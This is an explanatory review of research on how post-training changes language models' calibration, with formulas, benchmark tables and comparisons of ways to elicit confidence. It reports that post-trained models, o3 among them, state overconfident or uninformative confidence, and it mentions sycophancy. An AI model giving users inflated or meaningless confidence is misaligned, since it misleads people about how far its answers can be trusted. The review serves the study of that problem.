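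### When one temperature can undo the change

Raising the odds to a power is the same as dividing the log-probabilities by a constant. At β = 1 the constant is 0.5, so dividing the new log-probabilities by 2 turns 0.845 back into 0.7. If the raters' split matches the model's starting probabilities on every question, the same constant works for all of them. This is why temperature scaling can sometimes restore calibration after preference training.

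The match is only approximate for the correctness reward. At β = 0.1, the temperature that returns 0.92 to 0.6 turns 0.99996 into 0.85, although that group of answers was right 90% of the time. Temperature also cannot help when raters' preferences change which answer is most probable, because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, but 80% of raters prefer the other one. At β = 1, the odds of the right answer fall from 1.5 to 0.375, which lowers its probability to 0.27.

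### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues used the same two-response formula, but they wanted the trained model to reproduce the proportions in which people hold different preferences. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model prefers them by 90% to 10%. At β = 1, this shift would occur if the starting model already favoured apples by about 79% to 21%, and the trained model would match the raters only if the starting model favoured neither answer. The bias remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and they show that replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of drift does not remove it. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the optimum that training approaches is still biased.

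In the extreme case, the starting model gives one of the two responses almost no probability. If a response starts with 1% of the pair's combined probability and 70% of raters prefer it, training at β = 1 raises its share to only 2.3%. Researchers call this preference collapse because the trained model's probabilities barely reflect the raters' preferences.

To see how common such lopsided starting points are, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta. The relative probabilities of the two responses were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They are not sure of the cause but suspect differences in the length of the responses. Ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a response about a thousand times less likely.

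This complicates the link to overconfidence. A long response can be improbable because there are many other ways to phrase it, and a model can assign one wording a much higher probability than another while remaining uncertain about the answer.

### A penalty that matches the raters

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a term that would remove the bias. They replaced the KL penalty with an unknown function R of a response's probability and asked which R gives an optimum with the raters' proportions, π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r). Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

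r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) + λ = 0

At the desired optimum, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more with respect to π leaves a differential equation:

π R″(π) + 2 R′(π) + 1/π = 0

Its solutions are

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants do not affect the optimum, since C₁ adds the same amount to every response and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its responses are. Maximizing the average of r(y) − log π(y) turns a 70–30 split among raters into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whatever the starting model's probabilities were.

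The new term amounts to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a starting model that gives every string of tokens the same probability. Replacing the original starting model caused trouble in practice, because that model keeps the output readable. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so nearly all possible strings are nonsense, and a reward model trained on real responses may not score nonsense low enough. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the new term, its perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns its text higher probability, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

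They therefore applied the new term only to responses that the starting model gave at least a certain probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They then measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. At β = 1, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A perfect match would give zero, so even the improved models were far from reproducing the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity also rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

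The method also does not aim at calibration on factual questions. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the raters' proportions only on questions of opinion that have no single correct answer. On a factual question, matching the raters would calibrate a model only if the share of raters who choose an answer equalled that answer's chance of being right. If 70% of raters believed a misconception, the method would give it a probability of 0.7.

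In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless use preference collapse to explain miscalibration. They apply the term whenever a model favours a preferred response more strongly than raters do. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right, and they propose calibration-aware fine-tuning to correct it. Response length cannot explain this overconfidence, since every option is a single letter. Multiplying the odds could explain it, but only if learning to choose more decisively between long responses also made the model choose more decisively between letters. The overconfidence Xiao, Hou and colleagues observe in aligned models is consistent with that, but it could have other causes.

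### Whether the probabilities should be calibrated

OpenAI's GPT-4 report plots the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options against how often those options were right. The model was close to calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. Some readers took this to mean that RLHF had made the model dishonest or less aware of what it knew. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in an online discussion of the report.

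He asked readers to consider a model that thinks the answer is 80% likely to be A and 20% likely to be B. A user would probably want it to say A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than say B one time in five. A base model predicts text, so its probability of writing "yes" can also serve as its estimate that yes is right. A helpful agent chooses the best thing to say. If it has to answer yes or no, it always gives the more likely answer, so its probability of saying "yes" no longer equals its belief in "yes".

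The two-answer example supports him. As β approaches zero, the probability of giving the favoured answer approaches 1, even though the reward depends only on correctness and the answer's chance of being right stays at 0.7. One commenter in the discussion argued that, on a yes-or-no question, these two probabilities should differ only if something besides factual accuracy influenced the reward, or if the evaluator had failed to elicit the probability properly. The example shows that neither is necessary, because a model rewarded only for accuracy does best by never giving its second choice.

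Another objection was that calibrated probabilities are useful. A participant argued that RLHF would be better if it worked like a proper scoring rule on factual questions, or at least on strict yes-or-no questions, because training would then directly reward accurate probabilities. The participant conceded that losing this property might not matter if users could get calibrated estimates by asking for them. Christiano agreed that RLHF probably is not a proper scoring rule, even when a user asks the model to quantify its uncertainty, because a learned reward function makes poor quantitative trade-offs. He considered this a separate problem from the one in the plot.

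The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the model's uncertainty should appear. Someone who reads only the answer loses nothing when the model always gives its best guess, but someone who relies on token probabilities or repeated sampling loses a warning. Over 50 samples, a base model that answers A 80% of the time would give a different answer about 10 times, while Christiano's helpful agent would give the same answer every time. How serious that loss is depends on whether the model still expresses its uncertainty in some other way, such as by writing "probably" in the text.

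The plot does not test whether the trained model exaggerates its stated confidence to earn a higher reward. One reader had assumed that OpenAI asked GPT-4 how confident it was and that the trained model exaggerated for this reason. A reply explained that the plot almost certainly used probabilities read directly from the model, and that stated confidence would need its own test. The reply also predicted that stated confidence would be much less accurate than the base model's probabilities and about equally good before and after RLHF, though careful training might improve it modestly.

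Another comment pointed out that post-trained GPT-4 was much better calibrated in the bins from 10% to 40% than in those from 60% to 90%. Christiano's argument does not explain this difference. Since a model that always gave its best answer would have no points in the middle of the calibration plot, the points GPT-4 had there suggest that it had evidently moved only part of the way toward that behavior.

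Partial sharpening may account for some of the unevenness. Suppose a calibrated model divides its remaining probability equally among the other three options, and training then squares every probability and rescales them, as in the raters' example at β = 1. An option at 0.25 stays there, because all four are equal, and options near 0.25 move little. After training, options given a probability of 0.3 would be right 27% of the time, but those given 0.8 would be right only 54% of the time. This pattern depends on the equal division. If one other option held all the remaining probability, the errors would be symmetrical around 0.5, with low probabilities too low by as much as high ones were too high. GPT-4's questions presumably included both situations, and the plot alone cannot show whether sharpening was the cause.

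### What changes after a chain of thought

Token probabilities can also look overconfident without any reward training if the model reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer given only the question is an average over all the reasoning texts c that the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c | question) × P(answer | question, c)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15, and the model then writes the number its reasoning has reached with a probability of 0.99. Averaged over the reasoning texts, the probability of 12 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.6. But an evaluator who reads the answer token's probability after one reasoning text sees 0.99 for whichever number that text reached. The model has already chosen the number in its reasoning, so the token's probability mainly shows how clearly the text leads to that number, not how often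 another attempt would have led to a different one.

In the notation of Nakkiran and colleagues, this is the difference between the model's confidence before the first token and g, its probability of ending with a particular answer given the text so far. As the model reasons its way to an answer, g moves toward 0 or 1. The model can predict its next token well and still be wrong about the question, because its conclusion usually follows from its earlier reasoning even when that reasoning contains a mistake.

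*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments on this effect in vision-language models. On OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, wrong answers tended to receive a higher final probability the more often the reasoning mentioned them. In a second experiment, the researchers asked a model to reason and answer, then to reason further and answer again with all the earlier text still in view. The first answer had a probability noticeably below 1, but after one further round the probability was close to 1. This is an extreme case, since the model could copy its earlier answer. The paper argues that ordinary reasoning has a weaker form of the same effect, even when it converges on a conclusion without stating the answer word for word.

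*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) examined text-only models, including two from the Gemma 2 family, and found that they concentrated their probability on fewer possible next tokens when given chain-of-thought prompts. This finding is weaker evidence about the models' answers, because part of the analysis measured the stock phrase "answer is", which becomes easy to predict once a prompt has established the format.

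Confidence measured by sampling several answers reflects uncertainty across lines of reasoning, because each sample contains its own reasoning. The probability of the answer token after a single chain of thought is high for both base and post-trained models. If a study compares a base model that answers directly with a reasoning model that thinks first, some of the difference in token-probability confidence may therefore come from the reasoning text, even if training did not affect calibration.

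## Released models measured before and after post-training

Researchers can directly test how post-training affects calibration by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities they assign to the answer letters. Most such studies use MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They consistently find that the post-trained model is less well calibrated on MMLU, but they disagree about which stage of training is responsible.

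### GPT-4

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two reliability diagrams show GPT-4's calibration on the same questions before and after post-training, with an ECE of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The caption describes the questions only as a subset of MMLU.

OpenAI's diagrams bin the probabilities of all four options, including those the model did not choose. If the four probabilities add up to 1, their average is 0.25. The average accuracy is also 0.25, because one option in four is right. Post-training cannot change either average, so if it makes high probabilities too high, it must also make low ones too low by the same total amount.

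OpenAI may not have used all four options when it calculated the ECE. In another test in the report, GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the English MMLU questions correctly. Suppose a model with that accuracy always gave its chosen option a probability of 1. It would be overconfident by 0.145 on that option and underconfident by about 0.048 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.0725. GPT-4's ECE was slightly higher, at 0.074, even though the model gave some options intermediate probabilities. Either the subset was harder than MMLU as a whole, or OpenAI calculated the ECE from the top option alone, as Kadavath and colleagues did. The tenfold increase is therefore easier to interpret than the value itself.

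Although GPT-4's calibration worsened with post-training, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose considerably after RLHF. The base model was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on these questions. The second calibration diagram is labeled "ppo", after the reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it shows the combined effect of everything OpenAI did to the model after pretraining.

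### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A low probability for the letter B can mean that the model doubts B is right, or that it was likely to begin its response with something other than a letter. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated these two kinds of uncertainty. For a response y to a question x, written in a format F, they split the probability into two factors:

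P(y | x) = P(y | x, F) × P(F | x)

The first factor measures uncertainty about the answer and the second measures uncertainty about the format. In an invented example, a base model begins its response with a letter 40% of the time and chooses B in 75% of those cases. The probability of B as the next token is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. If B is right 75% of the time, the model looks badly underconfident, even though its choice among the options is calibrated.

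He et al. compared the first two generations of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They used seven sets of questions, including MMLU, TruthfulQA, tests of logical and commonsense reasoning, and the classification of film reviews. Each model answered with no solved examples in the prompt and then with five. The answer was either a bare letter, such as "A", or a letter in brackets, such as "(A)". With brackets, the probability of the opening bracket estimates the format factor, and the probability of the letter after it is a cleaner measure of the choice.

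Without examples, the base models were underconfident when the answer was a bare letter, and they gave the four letters a low total probability. Five examples fixed most of this by showing the models what a response should look like. The brackets also helped, since adding examples changed the results less in that format. Uncertainty about the format may also explain some of the exceptions in the earlier intent classification comparison, whose prompts contained no solved examples.

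He and colleagues found that every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base version, averaged over tasks and answer formats. On MMLU, the post-trained models were overconfident with and without examples in the prompt. Examples changed how readily the models began their answers with a letter but had little effect on calibration, which suggests that post-training had altered how they chose among the options. Examples did improve calibration when the prompts were laid out as conversations, but the models remained overconfident. As model size increased, the difference in accuracy between the base and post-trained versions shrank and sometimes reversed, while the difference in calibration remained large. Post-training therefore worsened the largest models' calibration with little or no gain in accuracy on these tasks.

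He and colleagues then trained Llama-1 7B on an artificial task to find out which kind of change causes overconfidence. Each question named an English word and listed four words, and the model had to choose the matching one. The base model managed this only about 70% of the time without examples. Using LoRA's small set of added weights, they tried several versions of SFT and DPO:

- SFT on the format alone calculated the loss only on the opening bracket.
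- SFT on the choice alone calculated the loss only on the letter.
- DPO on the format alone preferred "(A)" to "It's (A)", with the same letter in both responses.
- DPO on the choice alone preferred the right letter to a wrong one, with the same format in both responses.
- Mixed versions of SFT and DPO trained the format and the choice together.

They tested the resulting models on MMLU. Training on the format alone, by either method, made the model more likely to begin its answer with a bracket but left its accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model given solved examples. Every version of the training that included the choice made the model overconfident, and DPO on the choice alone had the largest effect.

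SFT contributes to overconfidence even though its loss is proper. A model that learns to match words reliably should be very confident about matching words, but nothing in the loss keeps its confidence lower on law or chemistry questions, which do not appear in the training data. DPO's larger effect fits the previous section's point that its loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response grow.

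The experiment shows that training on one easy multiple-choice task can cause overconfidence on another. It doesn't show that ordinary post-training works the same way. Most example responses in ordinary post-training are free text, in which format and content are hard to separate, so He and colleagues present their training schemes only as a proof of concept. They also assume that a base model's choice among the options is well calibrated once the answer format is fixed. Their results support this assumption for Llama, but it may not hold for every model.

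### Six pairs of newer models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense made a more recent comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on MMLU. They also asked whether the chat template could be the real cause of the miscalibration. A chat template is the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's. Post-trained models learn to reply inside this layout, often with an opening such as "Certainly", so their first-token probabilities might poorly reflect the answers they would give.

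They therefore tested each post-trained model with two prompts. The first was the same plain text they gave the base model, ending in "Answer:". The second used the chat template, with the question in the user's turn and "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, so that the next token would be a letter rather than a greeting. The table gives the ECE in each condition and the post-trained model's error rate with the template.

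| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Share wrong with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

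With the plain prompt, ECE was 0.131 higher on average in the post-trained models than in the base models. The chat template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase.

The increase in ECE varied widely between models. With the same plain prompt, ECE rose by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 in Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase would be 0.093 instead of 0.131. In each family, the smaller model's ECE rose more than the larger one's.

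Accuracy improved after post-training in all six pairs, by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the plain prompt and a further 1.1 points with the template. But the Brier score worsened in every pair, from an average of 0.153 in the base models to 0.217 with the plain prompt and 0.232 with the template. Higher accuracy normally improves the Brier score, so the models' probabilities worsened by enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

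The paper's method section describes an ECE calculated from all four options, but the published values seem too high for that. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the questions with the template. If it had given its chosen option a probability of 1 every time, the ECE and Brier score over all four options would both have been 0.21. The published values are both about 0.42, which is what scoring the top option alone would give. The comparison within each pair still holds because the researchers used the same method throughout, but these values aren't directly comparable with an ECE that does cover all four options.

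If the values do refer to the top option, the last column of the table shows how close each model came to complete certainty, since a model that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. ECE almost equalled that share for both Gemma models. It was 89% of the share for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 82% for the 30-billion-parameter one, and a little over half for both Llama models. By this measure, model family matters more than size. Larger models have a lower ECE partly because they make fewer mistakes to be overconfident about.

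These differences between families suggest that training recipes matter a great deal, but we cannot tell from the comparison which part of a recipe is responsible. A released "instruct" model may have gone through SFT, distillation (training on the outputs or probabilities of another model), preference training and reinforcement learning on correct answers. The families also differ in pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense attribute the whole difference between the two versions to "instruction tuning", a term that other researchers often reserve for SFT. Their result is therefore not evidence for SFT over preference training as the cause.

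### Which stage does the damage

To separate the stages, researchers need to measure a model after each one. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, did this with LLaMA-7B, which is the same base model as Llama-1 7B. They measured ECE on three tasks:

- Predicting the next token at a random position in a passage from the Pile, a large collection of English text.
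- Predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, as a test of factual memory.
- Answering MMLU questions after five solved examples.

For SFT, the researchers compared two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. A GPT model generated Alpaca's instructions and responses from 175 seed tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's. The researchers cut the datasets to the same size and trained on each for three complete passes through the data. They trained either all the model's weights or, with LoRA, only a small added set.

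SFT generally worsened calibration on all three tasks. Training all the weights on Alpaca gave the worst results, while OpenAssistant did less harm. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its ECE then rose quickly. The model may have improved at first by learning to follow the instructions, then become too confident with further training on the same responses. With LoRA, calibration worsened less, and ECE often rose by only about 0.001 as training continued.

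Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they mapped the responses by meaning, those in Alpaca formed dense clusters, while those in OpenAssistant were more evenly spread. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in authorship, style and subject matter. The effect of longer training is more informative because the data stay the same. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, calibration generally improved or stayed good as pretraining continued but deteriorated under SFT, as one would expect if a model overfits a small dataset after several passes through it.

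They then applied RLHF to the model they had trained on Alpaca. They used GPT-4 to rank responses from several models, trained a reward model on the rankings, and trained the language model with PPO for three epochs. ECE did not rise significantly above its level after SFT, nor did it rise with further epochs. The paper concludes that RLHF has little effect on the calibration of an instruction-tuned model.

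He and colleagues also tracked models through the stages, using zero-shot MMLU questions (questions without solved examples), and got a different result.

| Study | Starting model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | ECE rises | No significant further rise with PPO |
| He and colleagues | Llama-1 7B | Confidence rises | Confidence rises again with PPO |
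| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Confidence unchanged, calibration preserved | Confidence rises sharply with DPO |

The Mistral result matches Nakkiran and colleagues' finding for the same Zephyr lineage. In both Llama results, SFT made the model more confident or less well calibrated, but the two results conflict on the effect of PPO.

One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for PPO. LoRA had done little harm during SFT, so comparing full SFT with PPO under LoRA is not a fair comparison of the two stages. The model had also lost much of its calibration before PPO, which may have left PPO less to damage. The reward models and preference data differed between the studies as well. He and colleagues report rising confidence, which worsens calibration only if accuracy does not rise to match.

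The Mistral result shows that SFT can leave calibration intact, while both Llama results show that it can also do harm. Preference training clearly harmed calibration in the Zephyr lineage, so a general claim that it adds little harm would be wrong. He and colleagues' results on an artificial task suggest that the training stage matters less than whether training pushes the model to choose more decisively between answers, which both SFT and DPO can do.

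A better test would start from one base model, train all its weights during both SFT and preference fine-tuning, and measure accuracy and ECE after each stage. It would repeat this with several SFT datasets and several strengths of the KL penalty. The existing studies vary too many of these factors at once, and the models they follow through each stage all have about 7 billion parameters.

### Deployed systems without a public base model

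Developers of leading commercial systems rarely release their base models, so outsiders can measure only the finished system. One regular source of such measurements is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The questions cover dozens of subjects; 24% are multiple choice, and 14% require interpreting an image.

According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), evaluators ask each system for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another language model extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. The scores therefore use verbalized confidence, not the token probabilities in the comparisons above. Scale AI calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, takes the weighted average and then the square root:

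RMS error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. In the first published results, the systems had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026, which include these systems:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Calibration error (%) |
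|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 54.1 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 65.6 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 68.4 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 75.6 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 94.3 | 83 |

The most accurate systems in this list have calibration errors well below the early ones, but part of the improvement comes from their higher accuracy. A system that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. Gemini's error of 50 is close to its 54% share of wrong answers, so it may have been nearly as certain as Llama 4 Maverick but right more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro had errors about 20 points below their shares of wrong answers, so they must have stated lower confidence on at least some questions.

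Systems with similar accuracy can still have very different calibration errors. On an August 2025 version of the leaderboard, systems with accuracies between 18% and 22% had errors ranging from 34 to 72.

The way Scale AI chose the questions also makes models more likely to look overconfident. Contributors could submit an open question only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions could look overconfident on a set that excludes the ones models usually get right. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's developers partly replicated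 this finding.

A low calibration error on these questions does not prove that a model is more confident when it is right. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined why OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a much lower error than its predecessors. The paper compared each model's error with the error that would result from replacing its stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100.

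| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

The three other models did much worse than random numbers would have. o3 did not do significantly better than random numbers, and its accuracy was not strongly related to its stated confidence. Its confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range, which lowered its average confidence. On a test where most answers are wrong, a lower average alone reduces the calibration error.

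Han and colleagues also tested the four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and each answered about 96% to 97% correctly. Average confidence was 100% for o1 and o3-mini and 99% for o4-mini, so their calibration errors were only 3 or 4. o3 had an average confidence of 84% and an error of 24. A post-trained model can therefore be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But all the models stated lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam than on GSM8K, so their stated confidence partly reflected difficulty, even where it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the exam.

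The wording of the request also affected measured calibration. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3 stopped giving confidences below 50% on GSM8K and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. The model did not give the requested explanation, and its accuracy barely changed.

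## Comparing ways to read a model's confidence

A model with overconfident token probabilities might still give a good estimate when a user asks how sure it is. Christiano's argument is consistent with this, since a model that always gives its best guess could still describe that guess as uncertain. Researchers who tested this reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they compared different things.

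### Asking for a probability

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five post-trained models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers instead of choosing from options, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

Many of the developers did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer. This is sampling confidence, though the researchers call it the model's conditional probability. They compared it with two kinds of verbalized confidence. In the first, they prompted the model for a single guess and the probability that it was correct. In the second, they prompted it for four guesses with a probability for each and kept the guess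 with the highest probability.

Each cell below gives the ECE for ten samples, then for the single guess, then for the four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
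| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

The single-guess prompt had a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of the 15 cases, and the four-guess prompt did in 14. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The researchers also tested phrases such as "likely", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. These worked about as well as a single stated probability. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve calibration.

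A lower ECE did not always make the confidence more useful. The researchers also scored how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones, with higher scores being better. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on TriviaQA, the single-guess prompt halved ECE, but this score fell from 0.865 to 0.793. Part of the drop may be due to lower accuracy, since a single answer is often less accurate than the most common of ten.

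The sampling settings may also have favoured verbalized confidence for the Claude models. The researchers kept the default setting, which samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7. A token with a probability of 0.75 would therefore appear in every sample. This makes the samples agree more often than they would under the model's full probabilities, so confidence measured by sampling looks more overconfident.

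### Agreement between samples

Xiong, Hu and colleagues were less optimistic about verbalized confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, counting, law and ethics. When they asked only for an answer and a confidence level, the models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63.

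GPT-4's lower ECE partly reflects its higher accuracy. On GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 with chain of thought stated 100% confidence in every answer. It was right 93.6% of the time, so its ECE was only 0.064. To control for accuracy, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. On those questions, the model with the better raw score was often no longer ahead.

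Xiong and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence with the agreement among five of its samples. The table shows GSM8K, the arithmetic set, separately from the average of the other four sets.

| Method | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after chain of thought | 0.101 | 0.548 | 0.288 | 0.564 |
| Several guesses with stated probabilities | 0.196 | 0.585 | 0.173 | 0.669 |
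| Agreement among five chain-of-thought samples | 0.063 | 0.927 | 0.218 | 0.681 |

Sampling clearly beat the confidence stated after one chain of thought, but its advantage over Tian and colleagues' several-guess prompt came almost entirely from arithmetic. On the other datasets, the several-guess prompt had a lower ECE and nearly the same AUROC. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main conclusions suggest. Sampling is especially informative when a model reasons, because separate samples can make different mistakes, but the questions in *Just Ask for Calibration* mostly tested factual recall.

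Xiong and colleagues also combined the two measures. One method weights each sample by its stated confidence. If three of five samples answer "Jefferson" at 0.9 and two answer "Monroe" at 0.6, the combined confidence in Jefferson is 2.7 / 3.9, or about 0.69, compared with 0.6 from agreement alone. Another method asks for several guesses in each sample and uses only their order, not the stated numbers. It then fits the probabilities that best explain those rankings.

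With GPT-4, the ranking method had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement, but its average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.676 compared with 0.669. The weighted method had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets in that test, but it did worse than chance on GSM8K, which left its average no better than plain agreement's.

### Rating every option

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether asking models for their confidence removes the calibration gap between base and post-trained models. It uses the six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models described in the previous section. For each MMLU question, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it using P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows average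 ECE.

| Model and prompt | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

Every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base version on all three methods, with or without the chat template. Percentages had the highest ECE for five of the six models, but phrases were worse for Llama 3.1 70B. Post-training therefore harmed the calibration of both verbalized confidence and token probabilities in these models.

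Since only one of the four options can be right, the confidence in them should add up to 100%. In the chat format, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, or about 50% to 79% per option. Someone who knew nothing about a question and stated 25% for every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875 when each option is scored separately. The models' percentages did much worse, with an average Brier score of 0.547 for the post-trained models with the chat template and 0.342 for the base models.

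### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense suspected that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They tested this by placing the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's message with the question. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 points for percentages and 26.8 points for phrases. For GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

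This is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. The wording also changed with the position of the answer, at least in the requests for percentages and phrases, which asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Either change could have contributed to the effect.

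The finding suggests a remedy. After a model answers, a developer can put the question and answer together in the user's message of a new conversation and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This takes a second query but no further training. In the MMLU test, it reduced average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. With phrases, the post-trained models were then better calibrated than their base versions, but with P(True) their ECE was still about twice that of the base versions. The benefit varied by model. The ECE of P(True) fell from 0.113 to 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B but hardly changed for Qwen3 4B.

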